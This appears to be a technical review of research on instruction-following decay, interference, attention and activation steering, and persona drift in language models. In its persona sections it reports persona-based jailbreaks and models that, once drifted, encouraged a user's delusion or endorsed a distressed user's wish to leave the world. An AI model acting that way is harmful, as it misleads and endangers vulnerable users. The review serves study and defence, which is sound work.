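Gong's claim that the results favour interference in every model is too strong. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, the top heads were off target on 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. These heads matter less in that model, so other heads may have found the letter. The test for being on target was also lenient, since the correct line only had to receive as much attention as each of the lines next to it.

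When the models accepted lures, their most characteristic error, attention was off target 91–96% of the time and usually on the lure. Gong argues that this is expected of heads that search for the current letter. But attention had already gone to the lure, so the distinction between failing to read the right item and being outweighed by a wrong one is less clear than the two accounts suggest.

The interventions have a similar problem. Sharpening exaggerates whatever preference a head already has. If a head scores a lure 2 and the correct letter 1, sharpening at the strength Gong used cuts the correct letter's share of their combined attention from 27% to 18%. The small effect of sharpening therefore doesn't show that attention was already on the correct letter. Gong also removed letter identity at every layer, which changed the keys as well as the values, so a blurred lure probably attracted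 less attention. Changing only the values would better test whether competing content spoils the answer once a head attends to the correct letter.

The evidence against dispersion as a general limit is stronger. A transformer with one attention layer outputs a weighted average of letters, and if the weights are fixed, no linear readout of that average can detect whether two letters match. A second layer lets the model copy the earlier letter to the current position and compare the two there. When Gong trained two-layer models with learned position codes on the task, d′ stayed between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N from 1 to 6. The pretrained models have 6 to 48 layers, so their poor performance must reflect what they learned in training as well as their architecture.

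Letter matching only partly resembles following a standing instruction. The competing letters are near-copies of the right one, whereas a system prompt usually has no near-copies. The prompts were also only about 300 tokens long, so attention dilution had little chance to matter. The standing instruction in this experiment was to compare letters N places apart. In 76 of 90 combinations of model and N, the models' answers fitted the correct distance better than any other, so they apparently mostly kept the rule but failed to apply it reliably. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) similarly found that language models could usually hold more in working memory than people can, but did relatively worse when they also had to process what they held.

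### Old values and new ones

Interference of this kind seems most likely when a conversation contains several similar items, such as successive values of a setting the user keeps changing. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of values for 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" followed later by "visual art: Basquiat", and asked for the latest value in each. As the number of values per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number. The wrong answers were mostly earlier values from the same category. Psychologists call this proactive interference, in which old information disrupts recall of new information. Telling the models to forget or ignore the earlier values barely helped.

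Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun kept input length constant, which rules out length as the only cause. To apply the same control to the French instruction, an experimenter could follow it with 5,000 tokens of English prose in one run and 5,000 tokens of numbers in another. If only the English prose led to English answers, the cause would be interference, but if both did, loss would be more likely.

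With a system prompt, the order is reversed, and the instruction comes before the competing text. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested 39 models by asking for either the first or the latest value in the same stream. All 39 did better on questions about the first value. With 50 values per category, they recalled the first one 96% of the time on average. With 300, they recalled the first 25% of the time and the latest only 3%. This is mildly encouraging for system prompts, although being first in a list of values is different from being an instruction.

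Chattaraj and Raj suggest that later values partly overwrite the first ones, but the stored keys and values in a complete cache can't be overwritten. The fall could come from dilution instead, since the stream grew to 13,800 entries and they didn't hold its length constant. They acknowledge that they tested none of their proposed mechanisms.

Some models hardly suffered from either problem. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 out of a possible 188 for first values and 170 for latest values, with all the levels combined. These scores need some caution, because GPT-5 and o1 tie for the top score on first values even though, at the highest level, GPT-5 was right 38% of the time and o1 100%. But if the Claude result is accurate, severe interference isn't inevitable in transformers.

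### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Sometimes the competing text is another instruction. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts with conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt requiring at least ten sentences and a user request for fewer than five. Linear probes on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the response would obey the system prompt, the user or neither. Their AUROC rose quickly across the early layers, levelled off around layer 10 and exceeded 0.89 for every kind of conflict.

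Zeng concludes that the model encodes its decision early. However, the AUROC pools all three outcomes, so a probe can score well just from how common each outcome is. If 80% of responses obeyed the user, 10% the system prompt and 10% neither, a probe that always output those percentages, whatever the activations, would score 0.85. The probe might also have detected the type of constraint, as Heo and colleagues' probe may have.

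Zeng also measured how much each constraint's tokens contributed, through attention, to the score of the answer's first word, which depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. In 26% of system–user conflicts, one constraint raised the score and the other lowered it, but the system prompt's contribution was at least as large as the user's in only 7% of prompts. When a single message attributed one constraint to a majority of professionals and the other to a minority, the majority's contribution was at least as large as the minority's in 71%.

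This looks like interference, because the model reads both constraints and usually gives the user's more weight. But in the other 74% of system–user conflicts, both constraints pushed the same way, so the method found no competition. The first word of an answer is also a poor guide to how many sentences will follow. Zeng then tried to strengthen the system prompt by adding a vector based on the majority prompts. In a test with conflicting word limits, answers became shorter whether the system prompt or the user had asked for brevity.

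### Naming ink colours in long lists

The Stroop task tests whether a person can follow an instruction against a strong habit. The person sees colour words in coloured ink, such as "RED" in blue, and has to name the ink colour rather than read the word. In *Deficient executive control in transformer attention* (2026), Patel, Wang and Fan gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images of lists of up to 40 words. The ink matched the colour words in some lists, clashed with them in others, and did both in mixed lists. The remaining lists contained either neutral office words or "XXXX".

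When a word clashed with its ink color, GPT-4o named the ink color correctly 91% of the time in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten, 22% in lists of 20 and 15% in lists of 40, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76% with 20 words and 24% with 40. People stay at around 95% even in very long tests. In lists that mixed clashing words with others, accuracy on the clashing words fell to nearly zero, according to EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*.

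The control lists make it unlikely that the models simply lost the instruction. Patel told Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that the models named the colour of "XXXX" with nearly perfect accuracy. If they had lost the instruction because the list was long, they should have failed there too. They failed when a readable word competed with the colour, and they reverted to reading the words.

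One possible reason for the effect of length is that the models copy their own mistakes. After a model mistakenly reads out a word, it may continue because its previous answers now look like word reading. But copying can't be the whole explanation. If GPT-4o had a constant chance of slipping at each word and never recovered, its 91% accuracy in lists of five would imply about 84% in lists of ten and 56% in lists of 40, far above the actual 57% and 15%. Longer lists must also have made the early words harder or raised the chance of a slip in some other way.

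### Does the failure come from the architecture?

The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, concludes that transformer attention is "fundamentally limited" in resolving conflicts over long contexts. Patel attributes this to transformers lacking a mechanism that lets a goal suppress a habitual response completely rather than just give it less weight. But the researchers measured only answers, not attention or any other internal activity, and the same answers could have several causes. Patel also told Dolan that more training data would probably let the models handle longer lists reliably. If so, the architecture permits the behaviour, even if, as Patel argues, the skill would be specific to this task.

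The problem may begin in the representation of the image, before any instruction matters. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models* (Teker, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP, which only matches images with captions. On images of a single colour word printed in a different colour, CLIP picked the right caption for the word 98% of the time but the right one for the ink only about 20%. The word was more prominent than the ink colour in CLIP's representation of the image. A language model that receives such a representation could represent its instruction perfectly and still have poor information about the ink.

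The prompt's wording also made a large difference. Qwen2-VL-7B named the ink correctly 60% of the time when asked a short question, but only 31% when a longer prompt told it to ignore the word. Teker and colleagues tried nine more wordings, and accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. A fixed limit on conflict resolution can't explain such a range. However, each image contained only one word, so these results don't explain the collapse in long lists.

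Patel and colleagues also say that the models fail to increase control as interference rises. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (Hu, 2025) found something closer to the opposite in images of two words. In 12 of 13 models, the correct ink colour for a clashing second word was more probable when the first word had clashed too. People show the same pattern. In one model, Hu disabled a group of features that was more active after such a conflict. Errors on a clashing second word rose from 2.5% to 20.8% when the first word had also clashed, and from 17.5% to 59.2% when the first word had matched its ink. Errors on a matching second word hardly changed. This is evidence that internal activity helps to resolve the conflict, although the features were active in many other contexts and disabling them sometimes made the model only repeat "ink".

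Hu warns that a clash between a word and its colour may simply make the task clearer. If the first word is "RED" in red, the answer "red" fits both reading and colour naming, but if it is "RED" in blue, the answer "blue" fits only colour naming. The model's own answer then serves as an example of the instruction. This might also explain why mixed lists were so hard for GPT-4o and Claude, since every matching word adds an answer that also fits the wrong task.

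Critics on Reddit objected that the two main models were out of date when the study appeared. The researchers had run a smaller test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in September 2025 and found only slight improvements. TechRadar adds that GPT-5 could do the task flawlessly in its "Thinking" mode by writing and running code, which Patel considers avoiding the test. Even these newer models are more than a year old, so we can't infer from the results how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

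### Models that choose what to attend to

If transformers can only weaken competing text, one remedy is to let the model choose which text to block. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, Ho, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) divided long inputs into labelled segments of about 2,000 tokens. While reasoning, the model wrote tags stating whether it needed the whole input, particular segments or only its own recent text. Software used these tags to block the other segments in the layers that would otherwise attend to the full text, giving them an attention weight of exactly zero. This is the kind of hard constraint that Patel says transformers lack.

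The models did this without extra training. Over 15 tasks with long inputs, Gemma-4-31B attended to 46% fewer tokens in total and lost 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. Qwen-3.6-27B attended to 20% fewer and lost 2.1 points. Ho and colleagues chose tasks that suited the method, and they report six others where it reduced accuracy or made the models attend to more tokens than usual. Still, the results show that a model can redirect its attention on demand when the surrounding software carries out its choices. The model writes those choices as text, so this differs from one goal suppressing another inside the network.

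The method could protect a standing instruction. A model told to reply in French could hide the user's long English quotation before answering, which should help whether the quotation was diluting attention to the instruction or outweighing it. Ho and colleagues didn't test this. They always kept the instruction and the question visible, and their tasks required finding and combining information rather than obeying one instruction over another. Hiding segments also lowered accuracy by about two points compared with using the same prompt without hiding. On the search tasks with many similar distractors, both models already scored 100% without the method, so those tasks couldn't show whether hiding distractors helps.

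## Can steering a model's internals restore compliance?

Ho and colleagues let models decide which text to hide, whereas in steering the experimenter chooses the intervention. Activation steering adds a vector representing the instruction to the residual stream, so it can work even if the prompt contains no instruction. Attention steering makes later tokens attend more to an instruction that is already in the key-value cache. If either method got a drifting model to return to French, that might also suggest why it had drifted, though an intervention can restore compliance without addressing the cause.

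### Adding a vector for the instruction

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, built a vector for each instruction by comparing prompts with and without it. Let $x_i$ be a request, such as one for facts about a footballer, and $x_i^+$ the same request with a demand for valid JSON, a data format. Then

$$v_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h_l(x_i^+) - h_l(x_i)\big], \qquad u_l = \frac{v_l}{\lVert v_l\rVert}$$

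where $h_l(x)$ is the residual stream at the prompt's last token after layer $l$. Averaging over $N$ requests cancels most of what is specific to any one of them, so the direction $u_l$ should mainly reflect the instruction. For format instructions, they added $c\,u_l$ at every token position in one layer, with

$$c = \bar z - h^{\top}u_l$$

Here $h$ is the token's current activation, and $\bar z$ is the average position along $u_l$ of prompts that contain the instruction. If that average is 10, a token at 4 is pushed by 6 and a token at 10 is not pushed at all. Activation capping, a remedy for persona drift, similarly corrects an activation only when it leaves a set range.

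This rule could also be used to track the strength of the French direction during a long answer. If $c$ rose before the model slipped into English, the direction would have weakened first. But $\bar z$ comes from the ends of prompts, so a lower value partway through an answer might be normal.

Stolfo and colleagues tested four chat models with up to 9 billion parameters on the format instructions in IFEval, such as answering in a particular language. Without a written instruction, the models complied about 10% of the time by accident, for instance by writing a sentence without commas. Steering raised this to about 30%, far below the 60–90% that the unsteered models reached with the instruction in the prompt. Adding steering to the written instruction clearly helped two of the four models.

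Averaging loses detail, which may be part of the reason. One instruction required the model to end with an exact phrase that differed from prompt to prompt, and a vector averaged over those phrases specifies none of them. Some language vectors also look imprecise. When Stolfo and colleagues checked which words each vector favoured, they found common German words such as "die" for German, but "Indian" and "India" for Hindi.

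A single vector, made from prompts such as "The answer should be brief", shortened Phi-3's answers. Raising its strength from 0 to 40 cut a film plot from 324 words to 23. At a strength of 20, Phi-3 also kept to written limits of one to five sentences more often. The vector shortens answers in general, which makes them more likely to fall under any maximum, but it contains no information about the limit itself.

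Stolfo and colleagues computed a separate vector for each word that a response had to include or avoid, using only 20 example prompts per vector. Adding the vector for including a word made the word appear more often. Adding the vector for excluding a word also made that word more likely, so they subtracted the inclusion vector instead. This made the unwanted words rarer, with or without a written instruction.

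They also steered Phi-3 for two instructions at once, such as writing in lower case and avoiding a given word, and compliance with both improved. They added the two vectors at different layers because merging several vectors into one had mostly failed in earlier work. Vectors from the chat versions of Gemma 2 also worked in the base versions. In the 2B model, the chat version's vectors worked better than the base version's own, which fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that tuning makes a model better at producing such a vector from an instruction.

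### A general push towards compliance

Heo and colleagues didn't use a separate vector for each instruction. They moved activations along the direction that their probe had found for compliance, and compared this with random directions:

| Model | Compliance, unsteered | Random direction | Probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 57% | 55% | 59% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 61% | 54% | 65% |
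| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 58% | 56% | 64% |
| Phi-3-mini | 71% | 63% | 74% |

Steering along random directions made results somewhat worse in every model, so the probe's direction shows a larger improvement over them (4 to 11 points) than over no steering (2 to 6 points). Heo and colleagues also trained the probe on the prompts they steered. When they held out 30% of the prompts, the results were similar but slightly worse.

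The researchers steered the activation in the last layer, at the end of the prompt. No later layer reads that activation, so if they changed nothing else, the steering could affect the response only through its first token. A better first token can help, but changing it is very different from maintaining a goal throughout the response.

### Four ways to boost attention

Attention steering leaves the instruction in the prompt and increases the share of attention, $\pi$, that a head gives to it. Li and colleagues' split-softmax method replaces $\pi$ with $\pi^k$ in every head, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and scales down the other tokens' weights so that the total remains 1. A smaller $k$ increases the instruction's share more.

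Zhang, Singh and colleagues introduced PASTA in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023). In selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all tokens outside the instruction by $\alpha$, set to 0.01, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. To choose the heads, they steered each one alone on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept those that ranked near the top on every task.

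*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces SpotLight, a method that needs no such search. It sets a target $\psi$ for the share of attention every head gives the instruction. If a head's actual share $\pi$ is below the target, SpotLight adds $\ln(\psi/\pi)$ to the scores of the instruction's tokens before the softmax, so heads further below the target get a larger boost.

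*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* describes InstABoost, the simplest of the four. It adds a constant $B$ to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens in every head, which multiplies their weights by $M = e^B$ before the softmax normalizes them.

The table gives the share that each rule produces in a single head. The three starting shares are what a 200-token prompt would have in texts of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens if all tokens scored equally.

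| Method | New share | From 20% | From 2% | From 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-softmax, $k=0.5$ | $\pi^k$ | 45% | 14% | 4.5% |
| PASTA, $\alpha=0.01$ | $\dfrac{\pi}{\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)}$ | 96% | 67% | 17% |
| SpotLight, $\psi=0.1$ | $\dfrac{\psi}{1-\pi+\psi}$ if $\pi<\psi$ | 20% | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| InstABoost, $M=10$ | $\dfrac{M\pi}{M\pi+1-\pi}$ | 71% | 17% | 2.0% |

Within a head, PASTA and InstABoost perform the same operation, and PASTA with $\alpha = 0.01$ is equivalent to InstABoost with $M = 100$. Both add a constant to the instruction's score advantage, which delays dilution but doesn't stop it. SpotLight's correction grows as the instruction's share of attention falls, keeping the corrected share near 9%. Split-softmax is between the two. With $k=0.5$, it reduces a hundredfold fall in attention to a tenfold one, roughly what Xiang's bonus would achieve at half strength.

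PASTA and SpotLight have to compute the attention weights before they can correct them, which makes them hard to use with FlashAttention, a standard way of speeding up transformers that never stores the full table of weights. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEKA, which avoids this problem by editing the instruction's keys instead. SEKA replaces a key $k$ with $k + gPk$, where $g$ is the strength of the edit and the matrix $P$ picks out directions in which keys vary with how relevant their text is to the question. It adds about 0.03 seconds per sample, compared with 1.03 for PASTA. A second version combines several such matrices, weighted according to the current prompt.

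### How much does a boost help?

PASTA produced the largest gains, but in two models that are now very old. It raised the share of LLaMA-7B's answers that were valid JSON from 60.0% to 96.6%. Steering every attention head, however, gave worse results than not steering. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because it amplifies the instruction at the expense of other information the model needs.

SpotLight steers every head, but far more gently, because Venkateswaran and Contractor set the target share at 10%. With SpotLight, the share of IFEval prompts on which a model followed every instruction rose by 5 to 11 percentage points in seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers report an average relative improvement of 26%, but that is the figure for the best model, and their results table implies an average of about 18%.

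The main comparison of the methods comes from the InstABoost study, which used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. These are some of its average success rates:

| Method | AI persona | Emotion | Question answering | Avoiding toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction only | 86.0% | 69.3% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| PASTA | 88.5% | 82.3% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| SpotLight | 79.0% | 92.7% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| InstABoost | 92.5% | 88.0% | 62.5% | 62.0% |

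SpotLight beat InstABoost on emotion, so the claim that InstABoost matches or beats every other method is slightly too strong. InstABoost's advantage is that it did little harm elsewhere. A difference-of-means vector was much less reliable, scoring 52.7% on emotion and 1.5% on persona.

The theory behind InstABoost treats each step of writing as a contest between rules. Suppose that $m$ rules from the instruction and $k$ rules from the rest of the text apply at some step, and that attention divides equally among them. The boost cuts the weight of each competing rule from $1/(m+k)$ to $1/(me^B+k)$. To override the instruction, the competing text must therefore push harder by a factor of

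$$\frac{me^B+k}{m+k}$$

With two instruction rules, eight competing ones and $e^B = 10$, the factor is 2.8. But the user's question also counts as competing text, so its weight falls by the same factor. If the boost is too strong, the model will follow the instruction and neglect the question.

The theory's predictions held up fairly well in a small model trained on logic problems. With a larger $B$, a disruptive passage had to be repeated more times before the model dropped a fact or ignored a rule. At $B = 2.5$, accuracy on undisturbed problems had fallen only from 99.6% to 99.3%. Real instructions are much less tidy than logical rules, and the theory doesn't explain how a language model would recognise which instructions apply.

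### The cost of too much emphasis

Strong steering damages answers in different ways. When the InstABoost study told a model to sound sad and asked it to define art, a strong difference-of-means vector produced repetitive nonsense. SpotLight with a 40% target produced a readable, sad answer that didn't define art. InstABoost still produced a definition at its highest strength.

Judging by the formulas, SpotLight's problem may come from how it treats heads that give the instruction almost no attention. It raises the instruction's share of attention in every such head to nearly the target, while InstABoost hardly changes them. Some of those heads may be doing unrelated work, such as processing the question. This explanation would also fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that the choice of heads matters.

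Kang and Kim, who found that two boosting methods could lower accuracy on IFEval, also tested steering on maths problems with a required output format. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used the format 79.2% of the time and solved 82.7% of the problems. PASTA raised format use to 99.2% but cut the share of problems solved to 48.1%. With SpotLight at a 30% target, the model used the format 98.8% of the time and solved 38.0% of the problems. Weaker settings reduced accuracy less. Zhang and colleagues had found the same trade-off in GPT-J, where the share of answers in valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5% while the share with the right content fell from 25.1% to 18.6%.

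Kang and Kim's own method, DIRECTER, adjusts the strength at every token:

1. Compute the next-token probabilities without steering. If the second most likely token is less than half as likely as the first, use them as they are.
2. Otherwise, multiply the instruction's keys by 100 in all layers and compute the probabilities again.
3. Accept the steered result if its top token was at least half as likely as the top token without steering.
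4. If not, stop steering the half of the layers that have the least effect, and try again until a result passes or no layers remain.

With DIRECTER, the model used the required format 99.1% of the time and solved 86.9% of the maths problems. On IFEval, the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction rose from 73.5% to 78.8%. In a test with several long documents, it scored 51.7, up from 40.9 without steering. Steering slowed text generation by about 16%.

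The check that prevents over-steering also limits how far DIRECTER can restore compliance. Suppose a model told to write in French gives the next English word a probability of 0.6 and the best French word 0.2. DIRECTER would reject the French word because 0.2 is less than half of 0.6. It could prevent a slip into English when the two probabilities are close, but it would not change the output once a long stretch of English has made the next English word nearly certain.

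### When the steering itself weakens

A constant push can also lose its effect as the context grows. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering that adds a vector $r$ to the queries, which changes the score of each token $j$ by

$$\frac{\lambda\, r^{\top}k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a vector for putting its whole response in quotation marks, then asked it to find facts hidden in texts of different lengths. SKOP is their improved version of the method.

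| Length of context in tokens | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks, plain query steering | 88.5% | 65.5% | 36.4% |
| Quotation marks, SKOP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 71.6% |
| Facts found, no steering | 100% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| Facts found, plain query steering | 99.5% | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Facts found, SKOP | 99.8% | 95.0% | 88.2% |

With plain steering, the formatting effect fell by more than half, which Luo and colleagues attribute to attention rerouting. A head usually gives 80% of its attention to a few "focus" tokens, and the added vector shifts some of that attention to the many remaining "tail" tokens. A longer text has more tail tokens to absorb the shifted attention, so the effect of a vector that acts through attention may itself be diluted.

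Removing every part of the vector that changes relative scores would prevent the shift, but it would also remove the steering. SKOP removes less. It takes the difference $\Delta k$ between the key of a focus token and the key of a tail token, over many such pairs, and calculates

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta k\,\Delta k^{\top}\big], \qquad \tilde r = (I - UU^{\top})\,r$$

The columns of $U$ are the main directions in which focus and tail keys differ, with enough columns included to cover 90% of $\Sigma$. The corrected vector $\tilde r$ is perpendicular to all of them, so Luo and colleagues call the projection key-orthogonal. The corrected vector can still move attention among the focus tokens or among the tail tokens. SKOP makes this correction only in the 20% of heads where the original vector would shift the most attention. The unsteered model scored 75.2% on a maths test. Averaged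 across the steered behaviours, the score was 22.5% with plain steering and 66.6% with SKOP.

The long-context evidence covers one model and one formatting task. None of the methods tested adds a vector directly to the residual stream, so Stolfo and colleagues' vectors might work better or worse in long contexts than those methods.

### From cure to cause

Most of these improvements came from tests where the instruction had little chance to fade. In Zhang and colleagues' formatting tests, the instruction stood at the end of the prompt, right before the answer, and boosting it still helped a great deal. The theory behind InstABoost predicts a benefit whenever other text competes with an instruction, even if the model's attention to the instruction hasn't fallen. A successful boost is therefore weak evidence that dilution caused the failure.

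A vector can also produce the right behaviour without being what the model normally uses, and forbidden words are the clearest example. Subtracting the inclusion vector kept a word out, but the model's activations after reading "do not use this word" pointed towards the word. Subtracting that vector therefore can't simply be how the model obeys the written instruction. Similarly, a French vector could work by favouring common French words, even though the model had originally been following a representation of the instruction.

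Some controls help show whether a gain depends on what was steered. Heo and colleagues used random directions to rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would help. The equivalent control for attention is to boost something other than the instruction. When Kang and Kim scaled the keys of random tokens in the prompt, average accuracy on IFEval rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, compared with 81.8% when they scaled the instruction's keys. About 40% of the gain therefore didn't require boosting the instruction, although some of the random tokens may have belonged to it. Xiang's placebo, a bonus on a later passage, served the same purpose.

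These controls show that the target matters, but not whether it had weakened before the intervention. To test this, an experimenter could record each head's attention to the French instruction at token 50, while the model is complying, and restore the same share at token 5,000. If French returned, the lost attention probably contributed to the slip. If French returned only after a much larger boost, something else was probably pulling the model towards English. To test a vector, the experimenter could remove its direction from a run that is still in French. If the model kept writing in French, it didn't need that direction.

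### Has anyone restored an instruction that had faded?

Stolfo and colleagues suggest that their vectors could counter instruction drift, but tested them only on short, fresh prompts. Li and colleagues used conversations in which compliance declined, as did Venkateswaran and Contractor.

Li and colleagues ran 16-turn conversations between copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, using 20 pairings of five system prompts. They compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages and with classifier-free guidance, which computes the next-token probabilities with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. Each method also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so they compared the methods at settings that reduced it by similar amounts. Guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly later. Split-softmax did better than repetition early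 in the conversation but worse in later turns, when drift is a greater problem.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on conversations with five user messages. Accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with SpotLight. Repeating the instructions at every turn limited the fall to about 5%, but the researchers report that SpotLight's accuracy was higher overall.

Both studies, like Xiang's experiment, applied the boost from the first turn, so these results show that steering can slow or prevent drift, but not that it can reverse it. They don't isolate attention as the cause either, because an early boost also changes the text and cached vectors that later replies build on.

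Li and colleagues' setup would allow a direct test of recovery. An experimenter could take conversations in which an unsteered model had already drifted into English and switch on the boost only for the next reply. The earlier text and its cached vectors would stay the same, so a return to French would have to come from what the model drew from the instruction while generating that reply. Boosting a different early passage as a control would show whether the instruction was responsible. If the reply stayed in English, the instruction might still be readable but outweighed by the accumulated English text.

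## Why does a model's persona drift in long conversations?

A persona is the character a model plays, including its manner, values and other traits. It is a useful example of a standing instruction because it applies to every reply, whereas a rule about writing numbers in words matters only when a reply includes a number. Researchers can also track a persona as a position along a direction in activation space, so they can detect drift without waiting for the model to break a rule.

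Some personas come from a system prompt, such as "You are HAL 9000". Li and colleagues' chatbots drifted from prompted personas of this kind. Chat models also have a default persona, the helpful assistant, which developers train into the weights, so it needs no prompt. It can drift too, but apparently for different reasons.

### Directions for character traits

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to find such directions from a description of a trait. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that the method compares a model's activations when it is prompted to show the trait and when it is prompted to suppress it, much as Stolfo and colleagues compared prompts with and without an instruction.

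Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They also found vectors for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. Adding a persona vector brought out the behaviour, and subtracting it suppressed it. The vectors also predicted how a model's character would change when it was fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples. However, Beckmann and Butlin note that the seven vectors are not independent, because they shift together during fine-tuning.

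### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates the default persona from all others. They used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and proceeded as follows:

1. Take 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and have the model answer 240 questions under each of five system prompts per role.
2. Discard the responses in which, according to a judge model, it didn't play the role.
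3. Average the residual stream over the remaining response tokens to get one vector per role, $\bar h_r$.
4. Do the same for the model's ordinary answers to get $\bar h_{\text{default}}$, then subtract the average of the $R$ role vectors:

$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar h_r$$

The resulting direction, $a$, is the Assistant Axis. It closely matches the main direction along which the roles differ. That main direction orders the roles similarly in all three models, with reviewers and consultants near the assistant's end and ghosts and bards near the other.

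When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and steered it along an axis away from the assistant persona, it gave itself a human name and claimed a decade of work experience. Steering towards the assistant persona made models less likely to give harmful answers to jailbreaks that assign them a harmful persona. The axis seems to exist partly before chat training, since steering base models along it brought out helpful human roles such as therapists and consultants.

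A model's position on the axis also partly predicts its next response. In one experiment, models played a role in the first turn and received a harmful request in the second. Their position in the first turn correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second. The correlation is only moderate because the axis measures how far the model is from the assistant and doesn't identify which character it has become. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

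### Which conversations cause drift?

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed in the assistant's usual range when the subject was coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. The pattern was the same for all three models and all three simulated users.

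The drift looks more like interference from the content of the conversation than like attention dilution. Dilution might explain why a model neglects its system prompt, but the tested models had no system prompt, so the context contained no persona instruction to lose its share of attention. Their default persona comes from the weights, which are the same at turn 15 as at turn 1.

Conversation length may still contribute, since the drift in therapy and philosophy conversations built up over several turns. But the simulated users may also have confided more or pressed harder as the conversation went on, which would also make the drift build up.

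The researchers also turned each user message into an embedding, a vector that summarises its meaning, and used it to predict the next response's position on the axis. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where the model was before, but their regression doesn't establish this. Nearly every message in a therapy conversation is about therapy, so an embedding can predict the typical position for that subject whether the latest message or earlier ones put the model there. To test their conclusion, they would have to send the same message after different conversations.

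One of their examples shows that a longer context doesn't always mean more drift. A user told Qwen to play a broker who deals in insider information, and Qwen's position dropped far below the assistant's range. The user later asked for practical explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the position gradually returned to normal. Qwen then refused a harmful request in half of the repeated runs, although the jailbreak was still in its context.

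### What activation capping changes

To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues introduced activation capping, which changes an activation $h$ only if it falls below a threshold $\tau$ on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - \min(h^{\top}v - \tau,\, 0)\,v$$

Here $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1. If the threshold is 20, a position of 14 becomes 20, while a position of 25 stays the same. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies the idea to a model's reasoning, but would call this a floor and use "cap" only for an upper limit.

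To be useful, the correction had to cover several layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. It reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Some settings improved scores slightly. But the researchers picked the layers and threshold by comparing many settings on these tests, so the results may be slightly worse on new prompts.

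The evidence that capping prevents gradual drift is weaker, because it comes from a few conversations replayed with the same user messages. Without capping, Qwen had encouraged one user's delusion that they were discovering a new kind of mind, and Llama had endorsed another, distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, Qwen was suitably cautious, and Llama recognised the distress and suggested talking to other people.

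This method protects only the default persona. A developer who wants the model to play HAL 9000 needs it to leave the assistant's range, so the floor would probably weaken a prompted persona.

### Prompted personas fade towards the default

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters and held dialogues of more than 100 rounds with them. Some dialogues were interviews about the character, while others consisted of ordinary requests, such as for a recipe or a travel plan. They cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions at each point.

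The models stayed in character less as the dialogues grew longer, especially when users made ordinary requests. In personality tests, their answers became less like the character's and more like those of the same models without a persona. All the dialogues fit within the models' context windows, so the system prompt was still available.

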